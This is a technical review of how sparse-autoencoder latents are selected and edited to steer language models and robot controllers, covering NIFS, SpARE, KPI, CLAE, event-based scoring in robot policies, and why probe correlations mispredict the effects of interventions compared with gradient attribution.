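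On toxicity, Llama 2 7B reached very high success rates with latents chosen by difference in means, but at those settings the model no longer produced meaningful text. The success rate was misleading because it measures the share of outputs that a classifier labels non-toxic, which can include gibberish. Liu and colleagues therefore set K to 100 for that case in their later comparisons.

They also tested whether the top 100 latents are the best set of 100. They kept the top 50, drew the other 50 at random from roughly the next 100 in the ranking, and repeated the draw 32 times. Some of the random variants beat the top 100, but the variants were similar to it, sharing about 75 of its latents on average. Even if all the sets are equally good, the best of 32 noisy scores will be about two standard deviations above average, so a winning variant needs to be tested on new prompts. The experiment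 is better evidence that the exact ranking matters little around rank 100 than that any particular variant is superior.

### Adding neighbors: the NIFS method

Liu and colleagues then looked for a rule for choosing better sets. They trained linear probes for the behaviors and compared each latent's decoder direction with the probe's. Similarity fell steeply with rank, but several low-ranked latents were still close to the probe. The researchers attribute this to splitting, in which some fragments of a concept score well and others score badly despite being useful for steering.

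Their method, Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (NIFS), tries to recover the low-scoring fragments. It works with any of the four scores:

1. *Form a pool.* Rank the latents as usual and keep the top 2K. For K = 100, the pool has 200 latents.
2. *Choose a core latent.* Take the highest-ranked latent in the pool and add it to the core set.
3. *Add its neighbors.* Find the pool latents whose decoder directions are most similar to the core latent's, and add a fixed number of them to the neighbor set.
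4. *Repeat.* Move down the ranking until the core and neighbor sets together contain K latents.
5. *Reweight.* Multiply each neighbor's contribution by its highest cosine similarity to any core latent. A neighbor with an average value of 2 and a similarity of 0.3 contributes 0.6.

With four neighbors per core latent and no overlaps, a set of 100 has only 20 core latents and 80 neighbors. NIFS can therefore replace much of the original list, although every replacement still comes from the top 200.

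The table shows how many percentage points NIFS added to the success rate of each score.

| Score | Llama: conflict | Llama: sentiment | Llama: toxicity | Gemma: conflict | Gemma: sentiment | Gemma: toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.08 | 3.02 | 4.50 | 1.19 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| SAIF | 1.79 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| STA | 1.19 | 2.15 | 2.21 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
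| SpARE | 1.63 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 0.30 | 1.99 | 4.21 |

All 24 differences are positive, but half are below 1.25 points. Liu and colleagues call 17 of them significant, using five random seeds and a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. They also tuned the number of neighbors in NIFS, a setting that plain top-K lacks, for each task on validation data. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, NIFS improved 11 of 12 results by up to 2.75 points and slightly lowered the other.

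A further comparison on toxicity with Gemma 2 2B suggests that choosing neighbors by similarity contributes to NIFS's improvement over plain top-K. Filling the neighbor places with random latents from the pool gave results 0.8 to 5.1 points below plain top-K, depending on the score, while NIFS was 1.0 to 1.7 points above it. Selecting ten times as many latents was also worse than plain top-K, by 1.4 to 3.3 points.

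It's less clear that the neighbors are fragments of the same concept. In Liu and colleagues' toxicity examples, a latent for anger has neighbors for profanity and strong negative emotion, with similarities of about 0.2. But a latent for differing perspectives in relationships has a neighbor for programming errors, with a similarity of 0.44. Since each neighbor's weight is its similarity, the programming latent would count for more than the profanity latent. Mistakes in the original ranking also carry over to NIFS, because a core latent unrelated to the behavior brings in its neighbors too.

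Pushing an activation along one decoder direction also moves it partway along any similar direction, so neighboring latents can affect steering even when nobody selects them. *Look Before You Steer* found that latents with many close neighbors tended to need less steering strength to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. The relation was strongest in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, with a rank correlation of −0.55, and disappeared in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. The paper attributes the effect to neighbors that serve the same behavior.

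### Setting K by a share of mutual information

SpARE adds latents from the top of the ranking until they account for a chosen share of the total mutual information in the layer, rather than fixing K directly. If a few latents hold most of the information, the set will be small. Zhao and colleagues hoped that SAEs of the same type could use similar shares, but they still had to tune the share on development questions. They settled on 7% for Llama 3 8B, 6% for Llama 2 7B and 1% for Gemma 2 9B.

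Keeping only enough latents to hold 1% of the total mutual information still selected between 55 and 107 in each of six Gemma layers, about 400 in all, counting those that favor the passage and those that favor the model's memory. Each layer has 131,072 latents, so if 60 of them hold 1% of the total, each has on average about 22 times as much mutual information as the average latent. The other 99% is spread over the remaining latents, and some of it is probably noise. The estimates can't be negative, so chance associations in thousands of unrelated latents add to the total instead of canceling out. The more noise the total contains, the more latents it takes to reach a given share.

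Zhang and colleagues, who also work on knowledge conflicts, use the same rule and report that good steering can still require more than 50 latents in a single layer. They steered Gemma 2 9B with each of these latents alone on 200 development examples. Most had weak effects, but a few worked better than SpARE's whole set. In layer 30, weak latents ranked above the most useful one, so any share large enough to include it also included them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* likewise found only weak rank correlations between its own discovery score and steering effects, with medians from 0.03 to 0.20 across four groups of tests.

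### Pruning with a graph of interactions

Zhang and colleagues' method, Key Path Identification (KPI), uses mutual information only to find candidates. From each layer in a range, it takes the ten highest-scoring latents that are more active when the model follows the passage. For Gemma 2 9B, the range is layers 18 to 36, which gives up to 190 candidates.

KPI then steers each candidate alone on ten examples and records which five latents rise most in the same layer and in every later one. It builds a graph by drawing an arrow from the steered latent to any of those five that is also a candidate. KPI ranks the candidates by their number of incoming arrows, on the theory that a latent activated by many others is where their effects converge. For Gemma, the measurements took about four hours on one GPU.

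Candidates in later layers tend to collect more arrows because more layers come before them. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues test the top-ranked candidates one at a time on a larger development set and find the layer that contains the most effective one. They keep only the top-ranked candidates in that layer or earlier. The final sets have only 8 to 15 latents across all layers.

They tested these sets on questions for which the unsteered model had almost always ignored the passage. Averaged over three models and two datasets, KPI made the model follow the passage in 66.8% of cases, compared with 56.7% for SpARE. The 18% improvement reported in the paper is relative; the difference is about ten percentage points. More than half of it comes from one of the six comparisons, Gemma on the Macnoise dataset, where SpARE succeeded in 43.0% of cases and KPI in 75.8%. Zhang and colleagues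 attribute SpARE's low score there to a poor choice of layers. The average gain in the other five comparisons was 5.6 points, and it reflects differences in layers and strengths as well as in the choice of latents.

The smaller sets also hurt accuracy less. On questions where the passage agreed with what the model had learned in training, accuracy without steering was at least 99%. It fell to between 77% and 95% with SpARE, but stayed at 95% or above with KPI. On grade-school math problems, Gemma's accuracy fell from 62.6% to 53.0% with SpARE's Macnoise settings and to 61.0% with KPI's.

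The selected latents depend partly on the dataset. Of the eight that KPI chose for Gemma on Macnoise, six also appear in its set for the other dataset, NQ-Swap. For Llama 3.1 8B, only three of ten do. A compact set can therefore work well even if other sets would too, and even if it omits some of the latents involved in the behavior.

### Too few latents or too many

A small K may leave out parts of a concept, because splitting divides the concept among several latents and absorption moves some of it into more specific latents that score badly. Editing only the top latent may then work on most inputs and fail on the rest.

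A large K can also turn the summed edit away from the behavior's direction, even when the added latents have no effect on the behavior. Suppose that ten of the top 20 latents each push the activation one unit along the behavior's direction, and that the other ten each push it one unit in an unrelated direction, at right angles to the behavior's direction and to one another. The sum has 10 units along the behavior and √10, or about 3, in unrelated directions. Now suppose that raising K to 1,000 adds ten more useful latents and 970 useless ones. The sum has 20 units along the behavior and √980, or about 31, in unrelated directions. If we scale both sums to length one, the part along the behavior falls from 0.95 to 0.54. Latents that push against the behavior would reduce it further.

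Zhang and colleagues varied the number of candidates per layer while holding the size of the final set fixed, and found that steering corrected fewer answers with either too few or too many candidates. With Llama 3 8B, it corrected 114 answers when they started from five candidates per layer, 141 with ten and 132 with thirty. With Gemma 2 9B the counts were 148, 150 and 135, so starting from five candidates instead of ten made little difference.

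A probe can provide a candidate value for K without any steering. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding concepts in image models, chooses the smallest number of latents with which a probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of one that uses all the latents, measured on held-out images. That many latents are enough to recognize a concept, but an edit may also need latents that add nothing to recognition. For instance, if two latents are duplicates, the edit may have to switch off both. Choosing K for steering therefore also requires steering runs at several values, on prompts not used in the final test.

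## A complete case: steering flying robots through selected latents

Das and colleagues call their method for steering flying robots Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing (CLAE). "Closed-loop" means the editor observes what the robots do after each edit and adjusts the next one. The study covers every stage from recorded activations to real hardware. The edited robots behaved very differently, but there is much less evidence that the scoring of latents was responsible.

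### The controller and its activation

The robots are eight quadrotors, small drones with four propellers, flying through a space with obstacles. Each runs its own copy of the same controller, which was trained with reinforcement learning only to reach a goal without hitting anything. CLAE leaves the controller's weights unchanged.

*Latent Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller of this kind. Each robot observes its own state and goal, the relative positions and velocities of its two nearest neighbors, and a 3-by-3 grid of distances to nearby obstacles. Small networks encode these three kinds of input separately, and their outputs together form an activation of 30 numbers. Later layers turn the activation into thrusts for the four rotors.

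CLAE also edits an activation of 30 numbers. The researchers recorded this activation during unedited flights and trained one SAE to reconstruct it. For each target behavior, they then ranked the latents by the split-stable score, which favors latents whose correlation with a measure is similar across groups of rollouts.

### Measures for three behaviors

| Behavior | Measures used to score latents | Measure of the result |
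|---|---|---|
| Following a velocity profile | Velocity along each axis, overall speed | Velocity error |
| Flying in formation | Fit to a square, spacing within each group of four | Formation error |
| Avoiding cameras | Sideways motion, change of heading, progress toward the goal, clearance from obstacles, collision risk | Total camera exposure |

The formation task asks each group of four robots to keep the shape of a square with side s. Four robots have six distances between them, and in a perfect square four of these equal s and the two diagonals equal √2·s. The error for a group sorts the distances from shortest to longest and averages how far each is from its target:

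E = (1/6) × [ Σ |d − s| / s over the four shortest + Σ |d − √2·s| / (√2·s) over the two longest ]

A square that is 28% too large has an error of 0.28. Four robots in a straight line, spaced one side length apart, have pairwise distances of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 side lengths and an error of 0.42. This error is also part of the reward that trains the editor, so closely related measures are used to choose the latents, train the edits and judge the outcome.

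Selecting latents for camera avoidance required proxy measures. The controller receives no input about cameras, so a rollout of the unedited robots contains no camera avoidance to correlate with the latents.

Stand-ins can work because the selected latents don't have to represent cameras. The part of CLAE that sets the edits has its own inputs, including a 3-by-3 grid of distances to the edges of the areas under surveillance. It can use that grid to locate the cameras and use the latents only to change the robot's path.

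The stand-ins still depend on someone guessing in advance how the behavior will look. In the study's examples, some robots flew around the camera areas, as the measures of turning would suggest, but others crossed them quickly. The paper does not name speed as a stand-in, although progress toward the goal is closely related to it. A poor guess could leave out latents that the best strategy needs. The researchers acknowledge that how to select latents in a principled way for behaviors outside the controller's training remains an open question.

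### How CLAE sets the edits

A small network, the *steering policy*, sets the gain and offset of every selected latent at every time step, but never sends commands to the motors.

The gain can range from 0.5 to 10 and the offset from −0.1 to 0.1. A latent with a value of 0.4 can therefore be set anywhere from 0.1 to 4.1, while an inactive one can change by at most 0.1. The decisions depend on the current values of the selected latents, some information about recent edits, and inputs specific to the task. These inputs include the difference between the robot's velocity and the reference for the velocity task, and the relative positions and velocities of the other three robots in the group for the formation task.

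The researchers trained a steering policy for each behavior with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward combines the task measure with a term for stable flight and a penalty for crashes. The crash penalty has a weight of 50, compared with 2 for velocity error.

### Results in simulation and on real robots

The researchers compared CLAE with the unedited controller and three other ways of editing. *Fixed push* adds a constant multiple of the decoder direction of the top latent for the behavior. *Linear probe* predicts the behavior from the raw activation and makes the smallest change that moves the prediction toward its target. *Gains only* is CLAE without the offset. Each result is an average over 1,000 episodes, and "safe" is the percentage of episodes without a collision.

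| Method | Velocity error (m/s) | Safe | Formation error | Safe | Camera exposure | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.322 | 99.0 | 0.280 | 99.5 | 3,597 | 99.1 |
| Fixed push | 0.305 | 99.0 | 0.466 | 22.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Linear probe | 0.294 | 99.0 | 0.315 | 95.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Gains only | 0.318 | 98.8 | 0.276 | 99.2 | 3,453 | 97.0 |
| CLAE | 0.085 | 98.7 | 0.086 | 98.5 | 1,151 | 95.5 |

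CLAE reduced all three measures by about 70%. Robots reached their goals about as often as before, with success rates of 89.9% on the velocity task (88.8% unedited), 99.4% on formation (99.7%) and 91.2% on camera avoidance (92.4%).

Collisions became more common but remained rare. The share of episodes with a collision rose from 0.9% to 4.5% on camera avoidance and from 0.5% to 1.5% on formation. Camera avoidance could also conflict with the original task. In one example with dense camera coverage, exposure fell to zero, but some of the robots stopped short of their goals.

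The fixed push and the linear probe are weak baselines because both come from work on single robot arms and neither learns from the reward, which CLAE trains on directly. Still, the fixed push shows what can happen when someone edits only the top-ranked latent at a constant strength. On the formation task, pushing along that latent's direction clearly affected flight, but it made the square formation worse, caused collisions in 78% of episodes and left the robots an average of 3.7 meters from their goals.

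The researchers also ran CLAE on Crazyflie 2.1 quadrotors, which are so small that all the computation has to fit on a microcontroller. They used the formation policy from simulation without further training. In the example flights they show, the unedited robots split up around an obstacle in the middle, while the edited ones stayed together. They don't report success rates for these flights.

### The offsets do most of the work

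The gains-only results deserve more attention than the two outside baselines because that version used the same selected latents and training as CLAE. Removing an offset of at most 0.1 eliminated nearly all the improvement. Velocity error fell by only 0.004 m/s from the unedited level, formation error by 0.004, and camera exposure by 4%.

Unlike a gain, an offset moves the activation even when the latent is inactive. CLAE therefore seems to depend mostly on having useful directions to push in, while the probe scores latents by when they are active. Latents that score well may also have useful directions, but the study doesn't test whether they do.

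Earlier work by the same group also suggests that how the edits are set matters a great deal. In the 2025 study, Das and colleagues tried to make robots safer by steering SAE latents that correlated with unsafe behavior. Across 2,600 test environments, steering reduced collisions from 5,623 to 2,896. The results varied widely with the size of the SAE, its sparsity penalty and the latents chosen, and some settings made flight unstable. CLAE also picks latents by correlation, but a trained policy then sets the gain and offset for each one. The policy can learn to leave an unhelpful latent almost unchanged by keeping its gain near 1 and its offset near 0, so a good final result doesn't mean that every selected latent was a good choice.

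### What the ablations isolate

The paper's design comparisons all use the formation task, with the same reward and the same amount of training experience.

| Version | Formation error | Safe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLAE | 0.086 | 98.5 |
| Fine-tuning the controller's weights | 0.199 | 93.5 |
| Training a new controller from scratch | 4.715 | 0.0 |
| CLAE with Gaussian edits | 0.761 | 2.6 |
| CLAE with squashed Gaussian edits | 3.276 | 0.0 |
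| Editing the full activation, without the SAE | 0.797 | 66.6 |

Fine-tuning improved the formation but made the controller worse at avoiding collisions. This supports editing activations instead of weights, at least for this controller and amount of training.

The Gaussian versions differ from CLAE only in how the steering policy samples its gains and offsets. CLAE draws them from a beta distribution, which has upper and lower limits. The plain Gaussian has no limits, and the squashed version forces its samples into the permitted range with a function that flattens out at both ends. Both Gaussian versions failed almost completely although they edited the same latents as CLAE, so selecting latents by behavior was not enough to make the edits safe.

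The last row is the most relevant to selecting latents. Without the SAE, the steering policy edited all 30 numbers in the activation, and formation error rose from 0.280 with no edits to 0.797. The researchers conclude that restricting edits to a small set of latents relevant to the behavior is essential. But this run removed both the SAE and the selection, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

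It also changed how many values the steering policy had to choose. Editing 30 numbers takes 60 values per step, a gain and an offset for each. The paper describes this as an increase over CLAE, so the selected set must have fewer than 30 latents. A random set of ten latents would need only 20 values, which alone might make training easier.

The possible edits may also have differed in size. The 30 numbers in the raw activation are not sparse like the latents, so if the researchers kept the same limits, the steering policy could multiply many of those numbers by up to ten at once.

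The 2025 study suggests that CLAE's full-activation run may have failed because it disturbed the encoding of the robot's own motion. If so, the failure is little evidence about the probe's merits. Das and colleagues used a classifier to flag activations that tended to precede a collision, and a second network to replace each one with a forecast of the activation closer to the crash. They wanted to exaggerate the danger so that the controller would react sooner. When they replaced all 30 numbers, collisions rose from 5,623 to 67,951. When they replaced only the parts that encode neighbors and obstacles, leaving the robot's own state unchanged, collisions fell to 583.

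Two further runs would have helped to separate these explanations. Giving the steering policy an equal number of randomly chosen latents would test whether the probe's selection helps, and giving it every latent would test whether a small set is necessary. The study reports neither run, so how much the probing step helps remains unknown.

### Missing details of the selection

The paper's appendices list the behavior measures, the reward weights and the limits on the edits. They don't give the number of splits used for the stability score or the number of latents in each set, which appears only as a symbol. The researchers also don't list the latents they selected, explaining that the indices are specific to one SAE and one controller. That is reasonable, but the number of latents would still help anyone repeating the method. Without it, we can't tell how much smaller the steering policy's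 task was than in the full-activation run.

The paper also doesn't report whether the rollouts used for probing came from different environments than the 1,000 evaluation episodes. Overlap would probably matter less here than in a study that reports the probe's own correlation as its result, because the edited robots had to fly new trajectories, but it could still favor latents that happen to suit those layouts. Using 1,000 episodes averages out differences between environments, but it can't measure how much the result would change with a new SAE, a new selection of latents or a newly trained steering policy.

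*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses separate data to select latents and to test the edit. It steers models that control robot arms and hands, and selects one latent per task from 24 rollouts labeled as successes or failures. It scores latents by how they rise and fall over short stretches of time, favoring those whose patterns differ more between successes and failures than within either group. It then tests the edit on 200 held-out rollouts per task. Over nine simulated tasks, steering one latent raised the average success rate of the model π0.5 from 69.0% to 77.7%, and steering the top four raised it to 80.0%.

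### Latents tied to events in a robot's motion

A robot picking up a bowl goes through distinct stages, and a single measure such as average speed would miss most of them. Jin and colleagues therefore score the latents of the robot models OpenVLA and π0.5 by how they change at particular events.

To find events without using the SAE, they reduce the path of the robot's hand to a few key points. An algorithm finds the smallest set of points that, when joined by straight lines, stays close to the recorded path, usually four to seven per rollout. They then group similar points within each task by the camera images, the state of the arm and gripper, and how far the task has progressed. Position alone would not be enough, because a robot may grasp and release objects in nearly the same place. They keep the groups that occur in at least half of a task's rollouts.

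The score compares a latent's values, from five steps before each event to five steps after, with three shapes: a brief peak, a step up and a step down. Subtracting the average from each shape keeps a constant level from affecting the score. A latent that stays at 5 throughout scores zero, while one that switches from 0 to 1 at the event scores about 1.65. Ranking by average activity would put the constant latent far ahead, at 5 against 0.55.

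Latents were ablated one at a time. In OpenVLA, ablating the five with the best event scores reduced task success from 68.0% to an average of 48.8%. Ablating those with the highest average activity, whether near events or over the whole task, reduced it only to about 64%, and with random latents ablated it was 68.7%. The event score therefore found latents that affect task success more than those a simpler score would have found. The CLAE study lacks this kind of comparison.

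The advantage did not carry over to π0.5. In the part of the model that processes images and language, ablating any single latent barely affected success. In the part that generates movements, ablating the most active latents did at least as much damage as ablating those with the best event scores. Ablating random latents there usually did much less harm, so both rankings were still useful for finding important latents, but using event timing worked no better than ranking by average activity.

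The selected latents were also not specific to the task in which they had scored well. Jin and colleagues took the top latent for each of 30 events and suppressed it in the original task and in a different one. OpenVLA's success fell by 17.8 percentage points in the original tasks and 17.3 in the different ones. With a milder edit, π0.5's success fell by 24.0 points in the original tasks and 26.9 in the different ones. They suggest that many of these latents are involved in movements common to many tasks, such as reaching and grasping.

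Breaking a task is also easier than changing how a robot performs it. In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues amplified three ranked and three random latents in π0.5 on each of two tasks and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. On one task, the best result came from amplifying a ranked latent to 1.5 times its normal value, which raised the lift by 7.2 cm. On the other, a random latent did best, raising the lift by 6.1 cm. The robot completed the task in every trial at those settings.

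Amplifying another ranked latent by the same factor raised the bowl 0.9 cm higher than no edit and 2.2 cm higher than amplifying a random latent, across 30 starting positions that the researchers had not used before. When they replaced the instruction with an unrelated one, amplifying the latent no longer increased the lift, so the edit could only adjust a movement that the robot was already making.

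## Why a latent that tracks a behavior may not control it

A latent can predict a behavior perfectly without influencing it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen) gives a minimal example. An activation consists of two numbers that are always equal, and the output is a copy of the second. Natural inputs produce activations such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), with outputs 1, 2 and 3. A probe on the first number finds a slope of 1, so it predicts that raising that number by 1 will raise the output by 1. But changing (1, 1) to (2, 1) leaves the output at 1, because the later layers use only the second number.

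SAE latents often fire together, for instance because a concept has split into several latents or two topics tend to appear in the same texts. A latent that the later layers do not use can then score as well as the one they use. A more sophisticated score would not separate the two numbers in the example either, because correlation, mutual information and similar scores are all computed from the same recordings, in which the two numbers are identical.

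### What natural activations leave open

More recordings would not help. Suppose the output is x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the two numbers and t is unknown. On every natural input x₁ equals x₂, so the extra term is zero and the recordings are the same for every value of t. But raising only x₁ by 1 changes the output by t. If t is 0, the edit does nothing; if t is 1, it does what the probe predicted; and if t is −5, it has a strong effect in the opposite direction.

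Guo, Li and Chen prove that the same thing happens in general. Let F(h) be the output of a network for activation h, let h₀ be one natural activation, and let v be a direction of length one at right angles to every difference between natural activations. Now define an alternative network output:

F′(h) = F(h) + t · v · (h − h₀)

For a natural activation h, the difference h − h₀ has no component along v, so F′ and F agree. For the edited activation h + εv, they differ by εt, where t can be any number. A score computed from natural activations and outcomes is therefore the same for every t, while the effect of the edit can take any value. The same holds for any edit that moves activations at least partly outside the range of natural variation, so such a score cannot determine even the sign of the edit's effect.

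The proof assumes we know nothing about the later layers that would rule out the alternatives. Limiting how sharply the output can bend doesn't rule them out, because the added term is a straight line. But anyone with the network's weights can remove the ambiguity by inspecting the later layers directly.

It's harder to say how much of a typical edit lies outside the natural range. The researchers compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and a group of n prompts can vary in at most n − 1 independent directions. Each group therefore covered at most ten directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and over 99.9% of a typical steering edit's length lay outside the directions its group covered. That figure mostly reflects the size of the groups, and the researchers note that it doesn't mean natural text as a whole varies in so few directions. If natural activations varied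 in every direction around each prompt, enough of them would reveal the effect of a small edit.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that observations can support claims that a component and a behavior are correlated, but claims about the effect of an edit require an intervention.

### Intervention attribution

The gradient of the output, written ∇F(h), supplies what the recordings lack. It lists how much the output changes per unit of a very small change in each number of the activation. If an edit adds Δ(h) to the activation, its *intervention attribution* is

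α = average over prompts of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

This is a first-order estimate of the edit's average effect, so it assumes the output's sensitivity stays constant while the edit moves the activation. In the opening example, the gradient is (0, 1) and the edit is (1, 0), so the attribution is correctly 0.

A latent has one correlation with a behavior but a different attribution, or estimated effect on the behavior, for each edit. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, while the change from an ablation depends on how strongly the latent fires. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradients needed to estimate attribution for all latents at once. Other researchers already use this estimate, called *attribution patching*, and Guo, Li and Chen judge probes against it.

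### Three sources of error in a probe

A linear probe also implies a prediction for an edit, namely its slope times the average change that the edit makes to the probe's input. Guo, Li and Chen show that the difference between this prediction and the attribution always splits into three parts:

probe's prediction − attribution = curvature + omitted variables − covariance of edit and sensitivity

They give a small example of each part in which the other two are zero.

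| Source of error | Natural activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1, equally often | h³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variables | two equal numbers | the second number | add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance of edit and sensitivity | 0 or 2, equally often | h²/4 | set to zero | −0.5 | −1 |

A probe can mispredict the effect of an edit when the output is a curved function of the activation, because the probe fits one straight line through all the prompts. Suppose the output is the cube of the activation, and the prompts have activations of −1 and 1. The outputs are also −1 and 1, so the line has a slope of 1. But the cube has a slope of 3 at both points, so a small change in the activation has three times the effect that the probe predicts. This error disappears if the output is a linear function of the activation,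 or if the activations follow a normal distribution that varies in every direction.

*Omitted variables* are parts of the activation that change along with the probe's input in natural data but that the edit doesn't change, like the second number in the opening example. An edit can also change something the probe doesn't read. For example, a probe may read only the last token of a prompt, while an ablation removes the latent from every token. If the latent never fires on the last token, the probe predicts no change, whatever the ablation does at other tokens.

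The *covariance* term arises when an edit is larger on some prompts than on others. In the third example, the probe's slope is 0.5 and the average edit is −1, so their product is −0.5. But the edit is −2 where h is 2 and zero where h is 0, and the output is sensitive to h only where h is 2. Multiplying the edit by the sensitivity on each prompt and then averaging gives −1. A latent that rarely fires can easily cause this error, since ablating it has an effect only on prompts where it fires, and the network may be unusually sensitive there.

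The ablation example also shows the weakness of a first-order estimate. Changing h from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true average effect is −0.5, as the probe predicted. The probe is right because the edit moves one natural activation onto another, and the probe's line passes through both. The attribution is right for small edits. For example, shrinking h by 1% changes the average output by about −0.01, while the probe predicts −0.005.

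### The gap in four language models

Guo, Li and Chen measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a published SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks include naming a country's capital, giving the opposite of a word, finding a word's last letter and adding two numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 for evaluation. The outcome was the log-probability of the answer, measured in standard deviations within each task.

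The researchers selected candidate latents with FDFI, a statistical method that scores how much each latent helps predict the outcome while accounting for correlations among latents. For each selected latent, they fitted a probe to the last token's activation along the latent's decoder direction, then compared the probe's slope with the attribution for steering along that direction. The attribution was far smaller, with a median size of 2.8 to 4.6% of the slope, depending on the model. The curvature term was typically 58 to 92% of the slope's size and the omitted-variable term 41 to 59%, so neither source alone explains the gap.

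Noise could produce a similar pattern, because a slope estimated from few prompts is often much too large in one direction or the other. The researchers therefore simulated what they would have seen if the true slope equaled the attribution. The median ratio would have been about 7 to 23%, and for each model all 20,000 simulated medians were higher than the observed median.

The evidence about direction is weaker. The slope and the attribution had opposite signs in 22 to 36% of latent-task combinations, but noise alone would have produced 39 to 45%. Both differed significantly from zero in only 141 combinations, and their signs were opposite in 27 of those.

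The researchers then ablated the selected latents one at a time and compared the change on each prompt with the changes predicted by the gradient and by the probe. In cases where the ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign 91 to 97% of the time, and the probe only 17 to 35%. Guessing would get about half right. The probe scored lower mostly because it predicted no change whenever the latent was inactive on the last token, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong.

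Averaging the probe's input over the whole prompt made the probe respond to the edit in at least 98% of combinations. But the attribution was still typically only 6 to 30% of the predicted change, and the two had different signs in 16 to 54% of combinations.

The size of the effect was harder to predict than its sign. Within a task, the gradient's predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, but only at about 0.6 for the two Gemma models. The probe's correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.42.

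One prompt for Gemma 2 9B illustrates the difference. Asked to continue "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first changed this to 0.353, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first ablation altered the activation four times as much. The gradient predicted both changes closely. The researchers picked the example from a task on which attribution had done better overall, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

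Multiplying a latent's average value by the network's average sensitivity to it also distorts an attribution, because it ignores the covariance between the two. For ablations, including the covariance reversed the sign of the estimate for 26% of combinations in GPT-2, 17% and 18% in the two Gemma models, and 4% in Llama.

### Where the gradient estimate breaks down

For tiny edits, the attribution must be accurate by the definition of a gradient. This was confirmed on 380 combinations whose latents had especially steep slopes, where each latent was steered by a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. The attribution had the right sign every time and a median error of about 0.1% or less, while the slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. But these edits changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, far too little to be useful.

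The attribution becomes less accurate as edits grow to useful sizes. When the researchers moved the activation by as much as a latent's highest recorded value would, the model's top choice for the first token of the answer changed in 5 to 22% of cases, depending on the model. At that strength, the attribution was wrong by more than half its own size for 4 to 24% of the FDFI-selected combinations. At five times that strength, the first token changed in 30 to 68% of cases, and the attribution was wrong by more than half its size for 65 to 74% of combinations. Even then, the attribution was more accurate than the probe's slope for at least 95% of combinations.

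The same problem affects how probes rank latents. A probe that overstated every effect by the same factor would still rank latents correctly, so the researchers also checked which method ranked the most responsive candidate first. They tested 28 combinations of model and task, where random choice would succeed about three times.

| Ranked by | Steering by one standard deviation | By the latent's highest value | By five times its highest value |
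|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| Probe slope | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| FDFI | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Attribution is therefore a good predictor of which candidate responds most to moderate steering, but it was little better than chance at the highest strength. The comparison probably overstates attribution's accuracy somewhat, because it used the same prompts to compute the attributions and to measure the responses.

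*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces the error mainly to nonlinear steps in the later layers, which change the output's sensitivity as the edit grows. The paper estimates this error with a second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the edit and H describes how the gradient changes. In the ablation example, the first-order estimate at h = 2 is −2 and the second-order term is +1, which add up to the true effect on that prompt, −1.

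Dividing the size of the second-order term by that of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score, here 0.5. If the score is near zero, the first-order estimate is probably safe to use, but if it is near one, the error may be as large as the estimate. The correction takes about three times as long as a single backward pass, so Zhang and Wang propose using it only on components with a high score. For large edits, they split the change into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, the error on Llama 3.1 8B fell by up to 82%. They have not measured how much extra error an SAE's encoder may add.

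### Does attribution choose better sets?

Guo, Li and Chen also compared whole sets of latents across 28 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they used six rules to choose sets of three to ten latents, ablated each set on prompts not used to choose it, and measured the absolute change in the answer's log-probability. The table shows how many standard deviations larger the average effect was with attribution than with each of the other rules.

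| Attribution compared with | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Combinations where attribution was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.396 | 0.370 | 2.033 | 0.185 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.415 | 0.276 | 2.044 | 0.278 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference in means | 0.331 | −0.005 | 1.795 | 0.236 | 24 of 28 |
| Probe slope | 0.454 | 0.506 | 2.137 | 0.309 | 28 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.290 | −0.209 | 1.380 | 0.206 | 23 of 28 |

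Attribution clearly beat correlation, the rank test and the probe slope. Its lead over the difference in means is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for five comparisons. FDFI did better than attribution on Gemma 2 2B, with an average effect of about 0.72 against 0.51. Across all four models, the 95% interval for attribution's lead over FDFI ran from −0.18 to 1.44, so it's unclear which is better. Most of attribution's average advantage over every other rule comes from Gemma 2 9B.

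Attribution's advantage over correlation may come partly from the signs of the selected latents' effects. The attribution rule maximizes the size of the summed effect, so it tends to select latents that all change the answer's probability in the same direction. The correlation rule ranks latents by the absolute value of their correlation, so it can select some that raise the probability and others that lower it, and their effects would partly cancel. Selecting only latents whose correlations have the same sign would make the comparison fairer.

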